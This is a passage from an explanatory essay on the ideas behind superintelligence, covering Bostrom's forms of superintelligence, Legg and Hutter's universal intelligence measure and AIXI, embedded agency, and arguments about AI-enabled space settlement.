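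*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, gives a more everyday example. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little faster than one. The notes suggest that a comparable speed superintelligence could do anything a collective could, at least as well, because it could work through the parts of a divided job in turn. Groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but a fast mind could try different approaches at different times. This is plausible if the fast mind can learn every speciality, though a sped-up copy of one person might keep making the same mistakes.

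A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* raised a more serious objection to MegaEarth. Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton, while today's far larger scientific workforce does not seem to produce proportionally more Newtons. Using four lists of significant advances, the commenter estimated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably grew by about as much, so the total output of advances hardly changed. The commenter blamed organisation, because scientists cannot read or use most of what other scientists produce.

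Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, thought the easy discoveries had run out. The graphene experiments that won a Nobel Prize were fairly simple, but within a few years a publishable paper might need layers of graphene and boron nitride stacked almost perfectly and wired at exact points. The commenter also doubted that science would keep its present pace if the number of scientists fell to the level of the 1700s.

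If poor organisation is the problem, a better-connected group could escape it. Bostrom imagines one made of a billion copies of the same program that pool their learning every hour. If discoveries are getting harder, the difficulty affects every form of superintelligence, and 700,000 Einsteins might make far fewer than 700,000 times as many discoveries as one. Lists of famous advances cannot show which explanation is right, partly because people may remember only so many great discoveries from each era, however many there were.

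### Quality superintelligence

A quality superintelligence is a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom says it would be at least as far above people in intelligence as people are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

Bostrom's main evidence that minds can differ in quality is the comparison between humans and other animals. Other animals lack complex structured language, make few or no tools, and have very limited ability to plan and reason abstractly. He argues that thinking faster or in larger groups would not remove these limits. Whales and elephants probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, and a sperm whale's brain is about five times the size of a human one. Ants already live in large, well-ordered societies. Chimpanzees and dolphins remain far behind people even after intensive training, while small, isolated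 bands of hunter-gatherers have highly developed versions of many distinctly human abilities. He concludes that the difference lies largely in how the human brain is built.

In his earlier paper, Bostrom described an experiment on whether dolphins can pass information to each other. Researchers divided a pool with a net, and a dolphin on one side learned to work a device that released fish on both sides. They then moved that dolphin across the net and put a second dolphin next to the device. If the first could explain the device, the second should have learned faster, but on average it took as long. Bostrom took this as proof that dolphins lack abstract language, though one task is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. He also suggested that a few simple changes in the brain might account for humans' intellectual advantage, since it evolved fairly quickly. If so, another small change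 might produce another large gap in ability.

His other evidence comes from people who lack one particular ability. People born with amusia cannot hum or recognise simple tunes but are normal in most other respects. Brain injuries can remove a single skill and leave the rest intact. These skills evidently need specialised circuits as well as general intelligence. Bostrom infers that there may be talents that no human has, because no human brain has the circuits for them. A mind with circuits for engineering or business strategy might do such work as effortlessly as people see.

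Both comparisons show that a mind can lack something important that speed and numbers do not easily replace, but not that important talents remain to be added above the human level. People might already have the crucial ones, with tools making up for much of the rest. A person with amusia, for example, can tune a guitar with an electronic tuner. In theory, anyone with unlimited paper and time could carry out any computation a computer can by following the steps. Bostrom accepts this but considers it irrelevant in practice, because a person of below-average intelligence could learn to follow such steps and still have no realistic chance of discovering general relativity.

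Bostrom expects a quality superintelligence to have its clearest advantage on problems with many interdependent parts, where nobody can check one step without solving the others. He suggests that philosophy may progress slowly because the human brain is poorly suited to it, and compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs.

### Could each form create the others?

Bostrom claims that any one of the three forms could, over time, develop the technology to create the other two, so he says they have the same indirect reach. A system's direct reach is what it can do without first building something cleverer. A speed superintelligence does best at tasks with a long series of steps and a collective superintelligence at work that can be divided, while a quality superintelligence is in some vague sense the most capable.

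A speed superintelligence made by emulating a brain would be software, so it could become a collective by copying itself if it had enough computers. Bostrom expects that the copies could not swap memories at first, because early emulations would lack the standard format needed to do so. A collective could improve communication between its members until they worked as a single mind. A quality superintelligence could design faster hardware for itself, or other minds to work with.

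The doubtful step is from speed to quality. If some ideas are beyond a human mind at any speed, the design of a better mind might be one of them. But evolution produced human intelligence from simpler brains without understanding anything, so a fast researcher could in principle do the same by trial and error. This could require enormous computing power. Bostrom estimated that repeating the evolution of nervous systems in a year of computing would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> calculations a second. Even the low figure is about 300 trillion times the speed of the fastest supercomputer of 2013. A deliberate search should need far less computation, but he could not say whether it would need a hundred thousand times less or ten trillion trillion times less.

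The claim is plausible if time is unlimited, but that condition makes it weak because, as Bostrom acknowledges, present-day humanity has the same indirect reach if it can ever build a superintelligence. He adds that any form of superintelligence could create the other forms sooner than people today could create one. This is likely but not certain, since a fast mind might still have to wait for factories, and an unwise collective might destroy itself first.

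### What the hardware comparison proves

Bostrom thought machines had much more room to improve than brains. A 2 GHz processor runs at two billion cycles a second, ten million times the peak firing rate of a neuron, which is about 200 times a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, and light is about 2.5 million times faster.

These figures limit a brain to no more than about a hundred sequential steps per second, which it makes up for by doing an enormous number of things at once. They also limit its size, because a signal can cross a brain and return within ten milliseconds only if the brain is smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic system with the same delay could be as large as a dwarf planet. The comparison is good evidence that thinking need not happen at human speed, and that machines have an advantage at any task made up of many sequential steps.

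A 2 GHz processor cycles about ten million times as fast as a neuron can fire, but a computer would not necessarily think that much faster than a person, because the brain's hundred billion neurons work simultaneously. Bostrom estimated that the brain performs between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. A 2 GHz processor doing one operation per cycle would need about 14 hours to match one second of brain activity on the lower estimate, and more than a year and a half on the higher. Running a mind at human speed would therefore take at least 50,000 of these processors. The fastest supercomputer when Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence* also used far more power than a brain, 17.6 megawatts compared with about 20 watts.

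Fast hardware also does not provide the software that superintelligence needs. In 1997 Bostrom predicted that supercomputers would reach the lower estimate of the brain's power between 2004 and 2008, and guessed that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them by 2012. The hardware arrived on time, and Bostrom reported in an October 2005 postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. But he also reported that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough in recent years. He put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50% in another postscript, from March 2008.

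## From 2000: measuring intelligence across all possible tasks

Good, Vinge and Bostrom all defined superintelligence by comparison with people. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter looked for a definition of machine intelligence that didn't depend on that comparison. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter observed that intelligence comes in degrees, rising from crystals through bacteria, plants and apes to people, and possibly on to AI systems or extraterrestrials. He proposed ranking every possible system by intelligence. If the ranking had a top, the system there would be the most intelligent one possible.

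Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, turned this ranking into a score. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) explains why an IQ test would not work. An IQ score compares a person with a larger group, but some machines might be many orders of magnitude better than others, and the comparison group would change every time someone built a new machine. They wanted an absolute score that would work for a fly, a person or a program. After collecting dozens of definitions by psychologists and other experts, they defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and gave each part of that phrase a mathematical meaning.

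### Environments, rewards and complexity

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment is whatever the agent interacts with. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it, so choosing an environment also sets the task. Animal trainers similarly use food to teach a dog a trick they cannot explain to it.

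Legg and Hutter's example is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the games. If each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, guessing two is better. An intelligent agent would notice the bias after a while and change its guess.

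The score covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a trillion random digits have high complexity because there is usually no shorter way to produce them than to list them. An environment of complexity *K* gets a weight of 2<sup>−K</sup>, so each extra bit halves its weight.

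This builds in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula, 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48, fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so they already reward people for preferring simple patterns.

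The universal intelligence of an agent π is:

*Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)*

Here μ is an environment and *V(π, μ)* is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in it. The score is the sum of these expected rewards over all environments, each multiplied by its environment's weight.

The formula gives a low score to the chess computer Deep Blue, which earns a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment and little elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation and repeats that action nine times out of ten. Agents that remember more or plan further ahead score higher still. In one environment, modelled on a playground slide, an agent can rest for a small reward or climb for no reward and then slide down for a large one. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom and rests,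 although climbing and sliding would earn it more than five times as much over two turns.

### A toy calculation and the choice of reference machine

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, and two agents.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Maze | 2 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
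| Card game | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Agent A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525, and agent B scores 0.2 + 0.175 + 0.075 = 0.45. Agent A scores higher even though agent B is better at two of the three tasks, because the guessing game counts for more than the other two combined.

If the complexities are reversed, so that the card game has complexity 1 and the guessing game 3, agent B scores 0.525 and agent A about 0.26, although neither agent has changed. The complexities can change because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. For example, card games have shorter programs in a language with a built-in command for dealing cards. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a reference machine, the universal computer on which they measure every program's length.

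For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters. Any universal computer can imitate any other using a translator program, so changing the machine changes complexities by at most the translator's length. But each extra bit of complexity halves a task's weight, so a 20-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

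Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can almost entirely determine an agent's score. In one environment they describe, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where it gets the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", where it gets none. On a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first move. They also proved that for any strategy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, one can choose a reference machine that puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes.

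If one agent did at least as well as another in every environment, and better in some, it would rank higher on every reference machine. Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens when the environments include all computable ones, because for any strategy there are environments that reward it and punish any departure from it. Therefore, no agent can beat another on every reference machine.

The usual reply is that these machines are contrived. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a practical test by sampling random programs from a very simple machine. The test behaved sensibly, and minor changes to the machine did not alter the overall results. They were encouraged that the first machine they tried had worked, but acknowledged that it was only one data point.

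Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to require short translators to and from an accepted machine, but someone must still choose the accepted machine. The requirement might not even exclude the unnatural ones, because some of Leike and Hutter's need only about ten extra bits to imitate an ordinary machine. The score is precise once someone has chosen a machine, but that choice partly determines which tasks matter most, which Bostrom left to the phrase "domains of interest".

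### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, as the top of the ranking. AIXI treats every program that could be generating its experience as a hypothesis, gives shorter programs more weight, and discards any program that a new observation contradicts. It then calculates the average reward for each possible plan under the remaining hypotheses, takes the first action of the best plan, and repeats.

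For example, suppose an agent has two buttons, and pressing the left one has just given it half a point. That result rules out a 3-bit program that predicted the button would give nothing. Two programs remain, and both predict that the left button will keep giving half a point. The 4-bit program predicts that the right button gives nothing, while the 6-bit program predicts that it gives a full point. Their weights are 1/16 and 1/64, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%.

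With one press remaining, AIXI presses left, because the right button is worth only 0.2 points on average. With ten presses remaining, it tries the right button first. If that press earns a point, AIXI keeps pressing right and earns 10 points in total. If not, it switches to the left button and earns 4.5. The average is 5.6 points, compared with 5 for pressing left every time. AIXI experiments when doing so raises the total it expects to earn, which in this case requires more than four remaining presses. It has no separate instinct for curiosity.

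AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher average reward across all computable environments when they are weighted by AIXI's own reference machine. Other agents can beat it in particular environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. Saying "yes" wins each of the first twelve notes, but at the thirteenth the stranger shoots anyone who says it. An intelligent player would have learned to say yes and would die, while someone not intelligent enough to see the pattern might say no and live.

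The reference machine also matters here because it sets AIXI's initial beliefs. Suppose it assigns 90% probability to a program under which the left button gives the same reward as before, but pressing the right button even once ends all rewards for ever. Trying the right button first is now worth only about 0.56 points, so AIXI presses left all ten times. Each press gives half a point, as all the programs predicted, so the false belief never weakens. Leike and Hutter call such initial beliefs a "dogmatic prior", and they proved that these beliefs can bring AIXI's score on an ordinary machine close to the lowest possible.

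One remedy is to make the agent explore more. A variant called BayesExp eventually performs about as well as possible on average, whichever reference machine it uses, but only by taking actions that it calculates are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap where no action is better than any other. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard for a generally intelligent agent would be.

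### Why no computer can run AIXI

Neither AIXI nor the score is computable. To find the shortest program that produces a given output, a computer would have to run all the shorter programs and check what they produce. Some of these never finish, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them in advance. Even if Kolmogorov complexity were computable, working out the average reward of every possible plan would take far too long.

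Hutter's original paper offers a computable version, which considers only programs up to a certain length and gives each a limited time to run. Hutter argued that it would outperform any other agent within the same limits. But it has to consider every program up to the maximum length, and there are more than 10<sup>301</sup> programs of 1,000 bits, about the length of a short sentence. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, constructed initial beliefs that stop this version from taking any action.

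Cruder approximations to AIXI can be run on real computers. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes one, MC-AIXI-CTW, that learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict text from the internet can be seen as a rough approximation to AIXI's method of prediction, with planning added afterwards. They acknowledge that the theory has not been the main force behind modern AI.

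Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although nobody can check for every regularity. In practice they run many tests and accept that a sequence could pass them all and still contain a hidden pattern. This reply defends the definition, but it does little to show whether a particular machine is a superintelligence, since a machine could do well in every environment tested and badly in others.

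### A continuum with a ceiling

On Legg and Hutter's scale, a superintelligence differs from other agents only in its high score. The formula contains no term for human performance, so it does not treat human level as a special point. Hutter argues that a yes-or-no definition of intelligence would need an arbitrary threshold. Genewein and colleagues drew on Legg and Hutter's score for their continuum from AGI to ASI.

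Nobody knows where people fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter expect a person to do well in extremely simple environments but are unsure about complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses. They suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind people. The scale therefore cannot yet show where AGI would fall, or how much higher a machine would have to score to count as superintelligent.

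The only natural reference point on the scale is its maximum, AIXI's score. The maximum is slightly below 1 because some environments never give any reward, and the minimum is slightly above 0 because others give reward whatever the agent does. Because the scale has a maximum, the idea of unlimited intelligence is misleading, even before considering the physical limits on real machines. The maximum does not show that machines could score much higher than people, because the human score is unknown. Scores are also not always spread evenly below the maximum. On Leike and Hutter's heaven-and-hell machine, no agent scores in the middle of the scale.

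The score also does not measure how an agent works. Leike and Hutter proved that a computer could get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by looking up AIXI's actions in a stored table, provided the table covered a long enough initial period. The table would be impossibly large, and nobody could compute its entries in general. The philosopher Ned Block used a similar table of answers to argue that a machine could pass a conversation test without being intelligent. Legg and Hutter would count such a machine as intelligent under their own measure, because it could solve a huge range of problems.

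### Averaging over irrelevant worlds

Most computable environments have nothing to do with medicine, law or anything else people care about, so a machine might raise its score by mastering abstract number games while remaining useless in a hospital. *Intelligence via ultrafilters (2019)* similarly objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the entire score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe can add no more than about 10<sup>−301</sup> to the score. A good doctor and a machine that could cure every disease might therefore have the same score to a hundred decimal places.

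This objection is serious, but it does not make the score a test of easy tasks. A short program can produce an intricate world, just as a one-line formula can produce the endless detail of a fractal. A complex environment can also be easy. Legg and Hutter describe an extremely complex one that always gives the maximum reward, so even an agent that does nothing performs perfectly.

Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the average to tasks that interest people now or will in the future. A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. A softer option is to choose a reference machine that gives these tasks short programs. Either change would make the score more relevant, but somebody would have to decide which tasks interest people, the kind of judgement Legg and Hutter had set out to avoid.

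A different objection is that no agent can be good at everything. The "no free lunch" theorems show that every method does equally well when averaged evenly over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter reply that these theorems do not apply to their measure, because it gives simple environments much more weight than complicated ones. An agent can therefore score higher overall by doing better in simple environments, even if it does worse in complicated ones.

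### An agent outside its own world

AIXI interacts with its environment from the outside. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. Nothing that happens in the environment can damage or rewrite AIXI. AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains it.

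Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that real agents, unlike AIXI, are smaller than their environment and made of the same sort of parts, which is why they can improve themselves. AIXI has no way to represent a change to its own program. This is a significant gap in a theory of superintelligence, because Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines designing better machines.

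The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter analyzed this idea in one of the simplest possible environments, where the reward always equals the agent's last action, either 0 or 1. They proved that for some sequences of actions the agent never reliably learns this rule, though nobody knows whether it would ever choose such a sequence. Rescaling the agent's predictions so that their probabilities add up to 1 solves the problem for every computable environment that involves no chance.

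Another repair gives AIXI and its environments access to a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that use the same device. AIXI can then model a world that contains agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, but AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would treat self-improvement.

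*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to several agents that all predict one another. Each agent's best strategy depends on what it expects from the others. If the first agent adds the second's strategy to its list of possibilities, its own best strategy may change. The second agent then has to update its list, which may change its strategy, and so on without end. Meulemans and colleagues proved that there is a way to predict that avoids this loop, because it already covers worlds whose inhabitants predict in the same way.

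Their agents can also behave differently from AIXI. Suppose two identical programs must each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Under classical game theory, each program should defect because that earns more points whatever the other does. An agent that predicts its own actions can treat its choice as evidence of what the other program will choose, so it expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and cooperates. Some decision theorists reject this reasoning because one program's choice does not cause the other's.

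The twin game also shows a limit of the 2007 score. Legg and Hutter's formula compares agents by placing each in the same environment. But in this game the environment includes the agent's twin, so changing the agent also changes the environment.

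## From 2003: space settlement and the very long future

Good expected ultraintelligent machines to speed up medicine and give useful political advice. Later writers added a much larger benefit, the settlement of other stars and galaxies. Bostrom made an influential case for settling space by estimating how many lives humanity loses by delaying it.

### The cost of a second's delay

Stars shine whether or not anyone uses their energy. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, treats the unused energy as a loss, because an advanced civilisation could use it to support people with happy lives. He estimates the size of the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way:

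1. The supercluster contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars.
2. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second.
3. A human brain performs at most about 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, and simulating a person's surroundings adds little.
4. One star could therefore run 10<sup>25</sup> simulated people at once, and the whole supercluster 10<sup>38</sup>.
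5. If each person lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10<sup>38</sup> lives. A century lasts about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> lives a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10<sup>29</sup>.

His second estimate assumes ordinary human bodies, so readers who doubt that a simulated person would be a person can still use it. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10<sup>23</sup> people, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

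The figure for a star's computing power comes from an unpublished manuscript and could be badly wrong. Even if it were a million times too high, the first estimate would still be about 10<sup>23</sup> lives a second. Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter, only that they are huge.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to make faster technology more valuable than almost anything else. People today can change the date of settlement by years or decades, while galaxies last for billions of years. If the supercluster stays usable for one billion years, starting ten million years late would waste 1% of that time. That is about the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of risk that humanity dies out before settlement starts. Bostrom therefore says that cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than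 ten million years.

The same arithmetic applies to superintelligence. If building one brought settlement forward by a thousand years, the earlier start would justify adding at most one in a million to the risk of extinction, unless the machine also protected humanity from other dangers. On Bostrom's reasoning, the case for superintelligence depends on whether it makes survival more likely, and hardly at all on how soon it could begin space settlement. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry, writers now often use the phrase for what humanity would lose by never expanding, although Bostrom coined it for what is lost through delay.

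### From Mercury to four billion galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out a method for reaching the stars, which Bostrom had not explained. They were studying the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens if intelligent life is likely to arise elsewhere. To find out whether aliens could have come from other galaxies as well as from our own, they asked whether humans could travel to other galaxies.

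They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does, including cells that reproduce and brains that think. They also assume that people can automate any task they can perform. They expect self-copying machines and AI to become available within the next few thousand years.

The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and launch the material into space, where other machines turn half of it into mirrors that orbit the Sun. The mirrors collect more sunlight and beam energy back to Mercury, so the mining speeds up. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material, and that each batch takes five years to become working mirrors.

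On these assumptions, the first square kilometre lifts about 33 kilograms of material a second, enough in five years for roughly 670 square kilometres of mirror half a millimetre thick. Six such rounds of growth would be enough to surround the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own model, dismantling the planet takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years. The result is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate collectors that captures much of the Sun's output.

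The swarm then powers electromagnetic guns that fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can land on an asteroid, build copies of itself and send them to other nearby stars. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a replicator weighs 30 grams, including its AI and arms. They point out that an acorn weighs about a gram and can build an oak tree using sunlight.

The guns get a probe up to speed, but it has to carry fuel to stop. If *m*<sub>0</sub> is its mass before braking, *m*<sub>1</sub> its mass afterwards and *v* the speed it has to lose, then:

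*v/c = tanh(s × ln(m<sub>0</sub>/m<sub>1</sub>))*

Here *c* is the speed of light and *s* measures how much push the fuel gives for its weight. For nuclear fission, *s* is about 0.04. To stop from half the speed of light, the probe must start out about a million times heavier than the replicator it delivers, or 31 tonnes for a 30-gram replicator. To stop from 80% of the speed of light, it would need to start at 32 million tonnes, so faster trips need better fuels.

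| Braking fuel | Speed, as a share of light speed | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.13 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

The last column shows how long the project would need all the energy the swarm collects. These times allow for two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at the highest, in case some hit dust on the way. They also depend heavily on the replicator weighing only 30 grams. In 1980 the engineer Robert Freitas designed a self-copying probe using far more cautious assumptions, and its replicator weighed 500 tonnes. With replicators of that size, collecting the energy would take between 938 and 11,400 years, depending on the fuel, which is still very little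 time compared with the age of a galaxy.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and fuel efficiency the weakest parts of the design. To reach the most distant targets with probes travelling at 99% of light speed, about 31 must be launched for one to arrive. The number grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about 700 trillion. They accept that this much dust would make it hard to get beyond the nearest galaxies.

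### Automation or superintelligence?

No step in this plan requires a superintelligence. Dismantling Mercury takes automated mines and factories that build more mines and factories. The launch takes many very powerful guns. The replicator needs an AI that can find raw materials and follow blueprints in a place nobody has visited, but the design doesn't require it to be smarter than a person. Freitas's version needed only basic AI. Armstrong and Sandberg count a spaceship full of human couples, with a factory on board, as a self-copying probe, although they consider it impractical. They think a major government could plausibly set up a small mining operation on Mercury with today's knowledge, at great expense.

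A defender of superintelligence can answer that showing a machine is physically possible is much easier than building one. Nobody knows how to make a 30-gram replicator, and Armstrong and Sandberg say that estimating when or how people could build such things is far harder than checking them against known physics. A superintelligence might solve in years problems that would take human engineers centuries, which is a good reason to expect it to bring settlement sooner. But Bostrom's argument gives an earlier start very little weight.

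Superintelligence would matter more if some part of the design were too hard for people to invent. The replicator is the most likely such part, but people could use the 500-tonne version instead and wait longer for the energy.

### A race for the solar system

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think settlement could begin much sooner than a few thousand years from now. They argue that once AI matches human researchers, the total amount of research done by AI will keep growing so fast that a century of technological progress will more likely than not fit into a decade. Robots could then build factories that make more robots, much as Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors supply the energy to build more mirrors. The argument starts from human-level AI, although they expect AI to go well beyond that level.

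They treat the resources of space mainly as something to fight over or share. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so industry elsewhere in the solar system could dwarf Earth's. A country or company that got there first could turn a brief technological lead into permanent dominance without attacking anyone. They compare this to Russia, which expanded its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and still draws power from that land. Settling other stars could make the advantage last even longer, because a star system seems easier to defend than to attack.

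MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that about ten billion galaxies are reachable, more than twice Armstrong and Sandberg's highest figure. Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright galaxies, which may explain part of the difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that sending a one-kilogram probe to each galaxy at 99% of light speed would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. This is a bare minimum that assumes one probe per galaxy, no wasted energy and no fuel for stopping. Armstrong and Sandberg's closest equivalent also leaves out the braking rockets but includes spare probes and energy losses. It requires about 24 minutes of the Sun's output for fewer than half as many galaxies.

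Because early claims might be permanent, MacAskill and Moorhouse want rules in place beforehand. Countries could ban the ownership of space resources or require United Nations approval to use them. The rules could take effect only when needed, for example once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. *How to make the future better* adds that the United States could set a precedent without waiting for a treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest a temporary agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system, so that people could first get a superintelligence's advice on how to govern what comes next.

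### Space in the plans of AI companies

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman uses space as an example of fast progress. He writes that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence, and that by 2035 people will "maybe" start to settle space a year after solving high-energy physics. He doesn't say how this would happen, though elsewhere in the essay he imagines a million humanoid robots running the whole supply chain that builds more robots. His 2024 essay on the same theme was more confident. As quoted by PC Gamer, it listed a space colony, fixing the climate and discovering all of physics as "astounding triumphs" that would eventually become commonplace.

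In February 2026, Elon Musk merged his AI company, xAI, into his rocket company, SpaceX. His announcement, quoted by Fortune (2026), described the mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun" that would understand the universe and carry consciousness to the stars. According to Fortune, the mission statement in SpaceX's May 2026 filing to sell shares repeats the goal of carrying consciousness to the stars and also includes making life "multiplanetary". Musk has a financial reason to pursue this. Fortune also reported that he receives one large award of shares only if SpaceX reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and a permanent colony on Mars has at least a million inhabitants.

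Musk plans to use AI to fund space travel rather than to invent the technology for it. In his February announcement, quoted by Universe Today, he says data centres in orbit will fund bases on the Moon, a civilisation on Mars and eventually "expansion to the universe". Factories on the Moon would launch AI satellites with a combined power of 500 to 1,000 terawatts each year, enough to "harness a non-trivial percentage of the sun's power". At a steady 1,000 terawatts a year, reaching even 1% of the Sun's output would take 3.8 billion years, so the claim makes sense only if the factories also multiply, as they do in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury. That again requires automation on an enormous scale, but nothing Musk describes depends on a mind far above the human level.

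### Are more lives better?

Bostrom's numbers matter only to someone who thinks creating an extra happy person makes the world better. Many people think instead that morality is about helping people who exist or will exist anyway, and that nobody is worse off for never having been born. Bostrom calls this a person-affecting view and considers what follows from it.

If nobody alive today will live to see the galaxies settled, the main harm of human extinction is the years of life that living people would lose. At about 40 years each for the six billion people alive in 2003, that is 240 billion years. Bostrom ranks such a loss with world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but no longer more important than everything else.

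He then argues that some people alive today might live long enough to benefit, either because Vinge's singularity happens or because researchers learn to stop ageing. Given how often technological forecasts fail, he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1%. If the reward is billions of years of excellent life, even a 1% chance is worth a lot. Someone who reasons this way has to care about speed as well as safety, because people who die of old age will miss the benefits. Superintelligence might help living people survive until settlement begins, so it looks more attractive on the person-affecting view than on Bostrom's original one.

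This depends on whether vast resources would keep making a person's life better. Bostrom concedes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money, but argues that future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, whose value need not diminish in the same way. That may be true, but the only evidence he offers from actual lives suggests the opposite.

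Bostrom's original argument also assumes that the new lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, because a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could surely provide decent conditions. But it might not provide them. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that companies will design digital minds to be as productive as possible, and compare them to factory-farmed chickens, bred for fast growth and raised in vast numbers. If the simulated people in Bostrom's estimate lived like that, settling the supercluster would create suffering on the same enormous scale. The more lives there would be, the more important it is to get the conditions right first, which is another reason to put safety before speed.

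### Would people want a settled universe?

Armstrong and Sandberg think someone would probably settle other galaxies even if most people preferred to leave them alone. As energy becomes plentiful, a small group could launch the probes by itself. Such groups could include space enthusiasts, some religious groups, utilitarians who want to fill the universe with happy lives, and people who want to escape a government they dislike.

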